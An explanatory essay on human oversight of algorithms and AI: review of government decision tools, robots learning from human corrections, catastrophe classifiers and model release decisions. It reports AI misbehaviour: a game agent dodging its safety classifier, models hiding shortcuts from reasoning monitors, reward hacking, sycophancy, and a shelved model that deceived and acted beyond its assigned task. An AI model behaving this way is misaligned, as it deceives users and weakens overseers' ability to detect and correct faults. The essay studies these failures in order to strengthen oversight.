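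In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the employees had the power to intervene but had the wrong intentions because of their targets.

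Neither case shows what reviewers could have achieved with enough time and support. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with Claude Code's approval requests, a high rate of agreement does not show how carefully people checked.

The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how much officials rely on the system and whether they have time to intervene. For important decisions, it suggests that a second official assess the case, either after the first or without knowing the first official's decision. When an agency can review only a sample of cases, the sample should cover different groups of people. The EDPS warns that errors in the remaining cases may go uncorrected.

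### Green's objection to oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including some about Allegheny's tool. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision.

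His first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. His second, which follows from the first, is that when a government permits a flawed tool on the condition that someone reviews its output, the review creates a false sense of security and makes the tool seem legitimate. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline official.

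Green proposes a middle course between banning government algorithms and leaving decisions to them. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise, the agency would have to publish its justification and get approval through public review before using the tool.

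The bail evidence supports Green's first objection for most judges, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment supports it for discrimination. Allegheny is a partial exception, but the county learned how its workers handled wrong scores only because of an accident.

Such evidence would be hard to get before a tool is in use. Angelova and colleagues needed more than three years of real cases to measure the judges' overrides, and even then most estimates for individual judges were imprecise. An agency could test staff on simulated cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that call workers may behave differently when a real child is at risk. The agency would probably have to run a small, closely monitored trial between the simulation and full use, and Green's rule would have to be loosened somewhat to allow it.

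The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. It warns that relying on reviewers alone can legitimise defective systems, and that some harm happens before the review. For example, if police arrest someone because of a system's mistake, an officer who later releases that person cannot undo the arrest.

### The case for individual review

One argument for individual review is that officials may know relevant facts missing from the data. Some of the Greek teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations about AI were about individual circumstances like these, and a more accurate marking system would not resolve those concerns.

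Green accepts that public decisions need this kind of discretion, because rules cannot anticipate every situation. But the bail study shows that access to extra facts is not enough, since the better judges used them to improve on the tool while the weaker ones used them and did worse.

A second defence is that people have a right to be heard, even if a hearing does not make decisions more accurate. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A reviewer who reads the same report as the software and never speaks to the person does little to uphold that right. The bail judges who decided before the hearing were reviewers of this kind, so their results do not show what a proper hearing could achieve.

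An appeal may protect this right better than a routine check, because the affected person can point out what is missing from the records. The EDPS recommends clear explanations, accessible appeals and ways for people to report errors. Appeals could also help an agency find repeated faults. However, people are unlikely to challenge a software-generated score if they do not know that it influenced the decision.

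Defenders of human oversight can also cite cases where overrides probably prevented harm. The strongest evidence comes from Allegheny, where call workers investigated many families whose risk the software had understated. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should give staff the autonomy to contradict a tool and help them recognise its mistakes. Their study shows that automatic decisions based on the faulty scores would have left out many of these families, though it cannot show how much abuse the investigations prevented.

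### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Researchers can measure whether officials' overrides improve on a tool when the law sets a clear goal and outcomes can be observed for enough people. Bail decisions in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied met these conditions, since judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may pursue several goals. A harsher sentence than the tool suggests could be a mistake about risk or a deliberate choice about punishment.

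To find out whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools, researchers would have to compare the tools that agencies adopt with and without such rules, or check whether agencies test their tools less thoroughly when a person will review the output. Experiments on individual reviewers cannot show whether this happens.

Legislators and courts have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a human decision. If a right to a human judge raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, there would be about one extra case of misconduct for every 42 people released. Researchers could estimate that increase, but they could not determine from the evidence whether the right was worth it.

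## Turning human corrections into training data

An official who overrides a score changes one decision, but if engineers train the next model on that override, it can affect every decision the model makes. One person's correction can therefore improve every system that uses the model, and a mistaken correction can spread just as widely. Most of the evidence comes from robots, because a person can take the controls, finish a task the robot was about to fail, and leave a record of how they did it.

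### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to teach a robot is by imitation. A person performs the task many times while software records the camera images and the person's actions. A model then learns to predict the person's action from the images. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

The recordings cover only the situations that a competent person gets into. If a steering policy lets a car drift towards the kerb, it has few examples of how to steer back, because expert drivers rarely drift that far. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the situations in the training data.

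*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast such errors can grow. Let *ε* be the policy's chance of error per step in the situations an expert encounters, and *T* the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make *Tε* mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which the policy gets every remaining step wrong. That first mistake can come at any of the *T* steps and lead to up to *T* mistakes in all, so the average total can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε*.

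For example, suppose *ε* is 0.1%. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake will average about 5 mistakes in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A policy that recovers immediately will average 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy actually reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
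2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the full set.
5. Repeat, then choose the policy that performs best in validation.

With enough rounds and data, at least one of these policies satisfies

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*<sub>*N*</sub> + a constant

Here *J* is the total cost of carrying out the task, *π* is the learned policy and *π*\* is the expert. The term *ε*<sub>*N*</sub> is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve across the situations collected. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

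The extra cost now grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*² if *u* stays small, as it does when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. Corrections therefore help most with mistakes that a person can still repair.

### One round of learning from interventions

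In DAgger, the expert only has to name the right action, but in many newer systems the person takes control of the robot, which also gets the task done. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, Sirius, which later researchers have used as a baseline.

Sirius starts with a policy trained on a small number of demonstrations. The robot acts while an operator watches continuously and takes over when the robot makes a mistake or seems about to. Software labels each step by who was in control. It also marks the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. These cover about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time, so they probably include the mistake.

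The next policy learns from all this data, but training weights some steps more than others. If a class of data *c* makes up a share *P*(*c*) of the records and should make up a share *P*\*(*c*) of the training, each step in that class gets the weight *P*\*(*c*)/*P*(*c*). The target shares in the table follow Sirius's rules, while the record shares are assumed for illustration.

| Class of data | Share of records | Share of training | Weight |
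|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Engineers then deploy the new policy and collect data from its work for the next round. After three rounds, Sirius's policies had the highest success rates on all four test tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. The share of steps under human control also fell. Only one operator took part in each task, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

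The weighting scheme treats the robot's behaviour as acceptable whenever the operator doesn't step in. A missed error can therefore do harm when it happens and again when the next policy learns to copy it. Because the human and robot together completed every task, the missed errors would mostly be ones that didn't prevent success, such as a rough grip or a knock against the table. If an operator noticed 60% of such errors, the other 40% would enter the training data as examples of acceptable behaviour.

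### Christiano's proposal and its overseer

People can't label every decision a busy system makes. In the mid-2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed labelling a small random sample, which he called counterfactual oversight. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the system first makes a decision, and a random draw then determines whether a person evaluates it. The evaluations become training data. If the system can't predict the draw, the evaluated decisions can't differ systematically from the rest. Like DAgger, this keeps the training data close to the situations the system meets.

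Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* builds a complete design on this idea. A learning program receives the question "What should the AI do?" and predicts which answer a human overseer, called Hugh, would rate highly. The system usually acts on that answer immediately, but occasionally it waits for Hugh to score it between −1 and 1. Before scoring, Hugh can ask the program further questions to help him decide.

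Checking fewer decisions lets people check each one more thoroughly, since spending 50 minutes on one decision in 100 takes no more time than spending 30 seconds on each of them. But the proposal's success "mostly rests on behavior of the human overseers", because the program learns to produce whatever they reward. To help them judge well, the proposal suggests comparing an answer with an alternative, asking a second AI to look for flaws, or waiting to see the results before giving a score.

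Waiting creates a new danger, because a plan could earn a high score by interfering with the evaluation, such as by replacing Hugh with a more agreeable rater. Under the proposal, another AI therefore helps Hugh check early that a plan won't compromise his judgement. He can then take his time deciding whether the plan works.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* acknowledges that the system can also wrongly predict what a person would approve of. Random checks would catch few of these mistakes in time. If Hugh reviews one decision in 100, then for every disastrous decision he sees, on average 99 other disastrous ones take effect unreviewed. Hugh can use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but preventing a rare disaster requires checking every action that could cause one.

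### Teaching a classifier to block catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a check on every action taken by agents learning to play Atari video games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating the ones that earned rewards. An agent that learns this way normally has to cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid one.

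For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. These decisions trained a classifier to imitate the person's blocking. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the classifier |
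|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by getting past the classifier. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, which earned more points than playing the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen for its enemy, the Coyote, where the classifier apparently did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained classifier cut the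 death rate to a twentieth.

Penalties without blocking did not reduce catastrophes to zero in any of the games. Even an agent that had mastered Pong attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 games, apparently because further learning undid what it had learned about avoiding such moves. In that setting, removing the blocker once the agent seemed to behave well would not have been safe.

The labour cost limits this approach. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

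*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, *ρ* rises to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which agents explore slowly, the researchers estimate at least a year.

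These figures assume that the overseer never misses anything, which is unlikely when only one frame in 100,000 is dangerous. The overseer could prevent every catastrophe in the experiment at the last moment, so they needed no skill at the game. A mistake that causes a catastrophe hundreds of frames later would be much harder to label.

### Robots that ask for help

Sirius needs one person to watch each robot. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and call for an operator when something seems wrong. A detector compares the policy's encodings of the robot's recent camera images with recordings of human demonstrations. If even the closest recording is too different, the detector raises an alarm, and the request joins a queue for the next free operator.

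The robot can then move back to an earlier position while a person resets the scene. This helps with mistakes that would otherwise be hard to repair, such as a mug dropped on its side. In DAgger's terms, rewinding reduces *u*, because the person starts from a point where the task is still easy to finish.

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug. Over three rounds, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. However, ARMADA started from a higher rate because rewinding adds human work, so its larger drop does not by itself mean that it ended up needing less help. Success rates are better evidence of learning, and ARMADA's improved by more than four times as much as Sirius's.

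The arrangement has the same weakness as remote assistance for cars, because people learn only about problems the machine detects. The detector's average accuracy across the four tasks was nearly 95%, but in a further comparison on the mug task, it caught only 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful attempts. When it misses a failure, no operator steps in, so the next policy has no correction to learn from. Some failures also persisted after retraining because the robot misjudged the mug's rotation or how deeply it had gripped the cup, and showing it better movements did not fully solve these perception problems.

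### Learning during deployment

Sirius and ARMADA retrain in rounds. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that instead updates the policy while the robot is working. TIDE trains continuously on new data and releases a new version of the policy after every five successful episodes. The robot adopts the new version before its next attempt. Each training session took less than an hour on a two-armed robot with tasks such as inserting a screwdriver bit and packing a chain into a box.

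TIDE divides its records into stretches of 50 actions and labels each one as human or robot, discarding any that mix the two. The policy learns from both kinds, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the label is set to "human" so that the policy produces actions like those in the human stretches. On the screwdriver task, this version completed an average of 80% of the task's milestones. The average was 65% without the labels and 67.5% when only the human stretches from the new data were used.

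In the screwdriver task, the operator controlled the robot for only about 48 seconds of the 21.6 minutes of saved activity. The rest was the robot's own successful work.

Gu and colleagues also tested a version that collected the same kinds of data for the same length of time but trained only afterwards. In 20 attempts per task without human help, TIDE succeeded as many times as this version with the screwdriver, one more time on each of two towel tasks and two more times on chain packing. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The benefit of updating during deployment was therefore speed, but such updating removes the pause in which someone could test a retrained model before it acts.

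### What the filters discard

At the end of each TIDE episode, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded. The system keeps confirmed successes and discards attempts that failed, ran out of time or had to be stopped. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may bias the data.

Suppose a robot tries to pack a chain 100 times and the chain tangles in 20 of the attempts. The operator rescues 12 of these and gives up on the other eight. The training set then contains only the 92 successful episodes, including the 12 rescues. It lacks the eight worst tangles and the movements that caused them, so the data makes it look as if the robot and its operator never fail.

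The filter also can't distinguish a clean success from a lucky one. If the robot strains a towel but still hangs it up, the episode counts as a success. A 50-action stretch that ends just before a takeover stays in the data as ordinary robot work, even if it contains the mistake that prompted the takeover.

Sirius can distort the record in the opposite direction. When Liu and colleagues limited its memory to 500 attempts, the best rule was to discard the attempts with the fewest interventions first. On two simulated tasks, this matched or beat training on all the data while using only 15% to 30% of it. But because the rule keeps the attempts with the most interventions, the remaining data makes the robot seem to need more help than it did.

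Both filters may be sensible ways to choose training examples, but an overseer can't use the data they leave to estimate how often the robot fails. To make that estimate possible, a company should also keep a separate random sample of all attempts, including the failures, which is the kind of sample Christiano wanted people to evaluate.

### Are the corrections right?

A system that imitates interventions relies on people stepping in at the right time and then doing the right thing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this, using eight participants experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

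The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action. In these tasks, a higher value means the robot is fewer steps from success.

The robot's chosen action was about as good when people took over as when they left it alone, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed in the steps before a takeover. People were apparently responding to this lack of progress rather than to a single bad move. This is a problem for Sirius's two-second rule, because the mistake that caused the stall may have happened earlier than that and would then stay in the training data as acceptable behaviour.

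Stalled progress was still a weak predictor of when a particular person would step in. On test data, a model based on progress predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions that someone would step in were right. Random guesses made at the rate people intervened would have been right 8.4% of the time.

The corrections were only somewhat better than the actions they replaced. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After a correction, the robot was on average 3.16 times as many steps from its goal as it would have been after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. People probably do worse in interventions because they take over in an awkward situation they didn't create. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from its goal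 than when the person took over.

These figures depend on the strong policy's estimates, which could undervalue a different but workable method, such as reaching for an object from the left when the policy would reach from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of this, since people's actions often had lower values than those of the robot's final policy even though both usually succeeded. Imitating a workable correction can still do harm if the robot ends up mixing two incompatible methods.

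The problem seems to be worse with more complicated machines. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, operators used motion capture to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The study reports that even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back while adjusting to the robot's position. A policy that imitated all the interventions often hesitated too, and it did worse on both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

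### Learning from imperfect corrections

Q-OIL, proposed by Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats an intervention mainly as a hint about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement and receives a small bonus, *b*, for each step that a person controlled. This encourages it to explore similar actions, while the reward for completing the task eventually determines which ones it keeps. Q-OIL still pushes the robot slightly towards imitating people's actions, because early in training even a flawed correction is more useful than a random movement.

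The bonus could teach the robot to value situations in which people have to rescue it. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, so a step counts as good if it leads to something good. With a single estimate of value, the bonus would also raise the value of the moments before the takeover.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates. For a step with reward *r* that leads to situation *s*′ and next action *a*′, they aim for these values:

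*Q*<sub>task</sub> = *r* + *γQ*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*<sub>optimistic</sub> = *r* + *b* + *γQ*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less, and *b* is zero when the robot was in control. The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic estimate. Both estimates use the task estimate for future rewards, so the bonus applies only to the steps the person controlled. As interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less.

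In tests on a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitating the corrections never succeeded. Q-OIL also needed only 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the other method. When pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the other method in 30%, but each had only ten attempts.

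In a related approach, *ROVE* separates the operator's adjustment period from the recovery that follows, and trains the policy to favour actions that a model judges to be useful. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Unlike TIDE, *ROVE* also uses failed attempts to teach the model what to avoid.

These results support treating corrections as evidence of uncertain quality. They don't show that people are poor overseers, because stopping a stuck robot can be useful even if the person's next movement is clumsy. A system can learn from when a person intervenes without copying what they do next.

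### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

Sirius, ARMADA and TIDE all report that people intervened less as training went on. If people intervene only when they notice an error, the intervention rate is the robot's error rate multiplied by the detection rate, *e* × *d*. The table shows two ways the intervention rate could halve.

| Situation | Tasks with an error | Errors noticed | Tasks with an intervention | Tasks with a missed error |
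|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| The robot improves | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The operator becomes less attentive | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12% |

A manager who saw only the intervention rate could not tell the last two rows apart, although missed errors are six times as common in the last row. Retraining could then make matters worse, because in a system like Sirius the missed errors would enter the training data as acceptable behaviour and the next policy would learn to repeat them.

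Both explanations can be true at once, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Operators may also get faster at correcting errors, which reduces the share of time under human control. In ARMADA, a less sensitive detector would lower the rate by triggering fewer requests for help.

Gu and colleagues recognise this problem and do not use TIDE's intervention rate to measure how well the robot works alone. They measured that separately by letting it attempt each task 20 times without help. The Sirius and ARMADA studies also report success rates, so their robots probably did improve. Such a test is easy when a robot is handling towels and mugs, but a company can't let a car make mistakes in traffic to find out whether its safety driver has stopped paying attention.

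### When training removes the evidence

Training can also make errors harder to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. If engineers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

The model may then mention shortcuts less often in its reasoning without taking fewer of them. A reviewer who judged the training by that reasoning alone would mistake this for an improvement.

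Human corrections could have the same effect even when reviewers mean to penalise only the shortcuts themselves. Suppose reviewers penalise 90% of the shortcuts that a model mentions in its reasoning but only 10% of those it doesn't. The model can then avoid most penalties by not mentioning its shortcuts, which may be easier to learn than doing the work properly. The Road Runner agent did something similar when it found a way to die that the classifier did not detect.

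To avoid this, engineers can penalize only what the model did, such as the code it changed or the tests it skipped, and leave its reasoning for overseers to read. This protection is incomplete because a model that learns to hide shortcuts in its actions may also learn to omit them from its reasoning. Reviewers therefore also need to compare the reasoning with the actions in a sample of cases, including some where the reasoning mentions no problem.

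## Deciding whether to release an updated model

A retrained model usually reaches the public only when someone decides to deploy it. That decision is the last human check in the offline loop, and a single refusal can keep a fault off every machine. But the people deciding have to judge from tests how the model will behave in situations it hasn't encountered yet.

### The stages of a release

Cautious teams spread the decision over several stages, which differ in where the model's inputs come from.

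| Stage | Source of the new model's inputs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training data | None, because training has not started | Wrong labels, missing groups, discarded failures | What a model will learn from accurate records |
| Offline tests | Stored or invented cases | Faults that someone wrote a test for | Faults that nobody expected |
| Shadow mode | Live cases, shaped by the old model's actions | Crashes, delays and strange outputs | The results of acting on those outputs |
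| Limited rollout | Live cases, some shaped by the new model's actions | Common harms and the direct effects of its actions | Rare or slow harms, and effects of scale |
| Full release | Live cases, mostly shaped by the new model's actions | Rarer harms, and the effects of many copies acting at once | Harms that leave no record |
| Rollback | Live cases for the old model again | Whether the problem stops without the new model | Damage that remains afterwards |

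Before updating the model in a warehouse arm like Robin, engineers who review the training data might find the mislabelled drops caused by worn suction cups. Offline tests would then show whether the new model ranks stored picks better than the old one.

In shadow mode, the old model controls the robot arm while the new one chooses a package from the same pile, and software records when their choices differ. When they differ, nobody learns whether the new model's choice would have worked, because the arm doesn't act on it. Shadow mode is more informative when people can learn the right answer regardless of what the model does, as when a biopsy confirms or rules out a diagnosis.

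In shadow mode, the old model also determines what the next pile looks like. If the new model would take the easy packages first and leave the awkward ones wedged together, that error would appear only once it controlled an arm, because until then it never works on a pile it has created.

Some errors become serious only when many machines make them. A self-driving car that waits at a junction where the traffic lights are out delays a few drivers, but hundreds of waiting cars can block one another. Other errors show up only over time, such as a chatbot's harmful effect on people who confide in it for months.

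Simulation lets a team test a model's actions without real consequences, but it can't reproduce everything those actions would cause. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test that put customer-service agents through 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The test caught failed calls to other software and a configuration that lacked the component for reading such calls. Because the engineers had replaced every tool that could change a record with one that returned a made-up response, the simulation could not test delays, lasting changes to records or side effects, and they combined it with live evaluation.

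Rollback limits the harm from errors that got through every earlier stage, but it cannot unsend an email or take back advice. Records of what the faulty model did also remain in the logs, and the next model will learn from them unless someone removes them.

### How many trials a rare harm requires

Suppose a team knows from long experience that its current model causes harm in 1 case in 10,000, and an update might have doubled that rate. The team will withdraw the update if the number of harms reaches a threshold, set so that an update that leaves the rate unchanged has at most a 5% chance of being withdrawn.

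| Cases handled by the new model | Expected harms, unchanged rate | Expected harms, doubled rate | Withdraw at | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 harms | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 harms | 14% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 harms | 54% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 harms | 84% |

A rollout of 10,000 cases would miss the doubled rate six times out of seven. Lowering the threshold to two harms would catch it 59% of the time, but it would also withdraw 26% of updates that had changed nothing.

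A clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe. If no harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.03% after 10,000 clean cases and 3% after 100 clean simulated conversations.

If the team doesn't know the old rate and has to run both models side by side, it needs more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, each model must handle about

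*n* = 7.85 × (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

cases. Here that is 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 for each model.

An update used on 1% of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would take 25 weeks to reach 100,000 rides. A larger rollout would reach that number sooner, but if the update had doubled the rate of harm, those 100,000 rides would still cause about ten more harms than with the old model.

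The case counts in the table also apply only if someone notices every harm. If people notice only 40% of harms, the team needs two and a half times as many cases. Teams can reduce the number of cases they need by counting a more common warning sign, such as hard braking. They need only about 1,000 cases to tell whether the sign occurs at a rate of 1% or 2%. This helps only if the warning sign rises and falls with the harm, and an update may change that relationship.

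### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company with large conversation logs can test a model on many realistic cases before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then estimates how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

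Ordinary safety tests use prompts that people wrote or selected to be difficult, so they don't show how often a fault will occur in normal use. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, though replayed conversations aroused about as little suspicion as real ones.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. The comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could measure.

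For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted exact rates no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, and these changes are the most important to detect when deciding whether to release a model.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as tools that responded differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

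The method has the same weakness as shadow mode, because the new model continues conversations that an old one shaped. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. This is some evidence that adaptation within a conversation mattered little for these kinds of misbehaviour, but it doesn't cover changes in users' habits over weeks. OpenAI has since applied the method to coding agents used inside the company, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the forecasts.

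### When a model's outputs become its training data

A deployed model helps to produce the data for its successor, so a small fault can grow with each round of training. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. Users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 50% of candid ones, and engineers train the next model to imitate the approved answers. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of flattering answers in round *t*, then

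*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> / (1 − *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) = (0.6/0.5) × *s*<sub>*t*</sub> / (1 − *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The share rises from 20% to 23% after one round, 38% after five and 61% after ten. Each approval accurately records what a user clicked, so reviewers who looked only for wrong labels would find nothing to correct.

The release check could also miss the change, because the share of flattering answers would rise by only 3 to 5 percentage points with each model, and users would like each one slightly better than the last. To notice the trend, reviewers need to compare every new model with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. They also need some judgements that don't depend on user approval, such as expert ratings of a random sample of answers.

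### The sycophancy release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the decision to release the update.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that rate the model's answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

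The update then went through the usual review. Offline tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

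OpenAI chose to trust the favourable measurements over the testers' unease and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse.

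The test may also have been too short to reveal the harm. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like a flattering answer at first but regret acting on it a month later.

The testers' unease was the only warning from people, but in its account OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt it or how often they felt the same about updates that turned out well. If testers are uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. A company can measure how well testers' concerns predict problems by recording the concerns before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

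OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported safety results for an incremental update, including tests for deception of users.

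### The model OpenAI shelved in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions.

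NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns behind the delay. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A test that counted only completed tasks might have favoured releasing the model, as the A/B test favoured a release in 2025.

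In both cases, staff doubted a model that looked better by some measures, and the company's leaders made the final decision. In 2025 the expert testers could advise against a release but not stop it, whereas in 2026 poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' and users' intentions, were enough to stop one. OpenAI had promised that a tester's vague unease could be enough to stop a release. The 2026 decision doesn't show that it now would be, because the concerns that year came with test results, which are stronger evidence.

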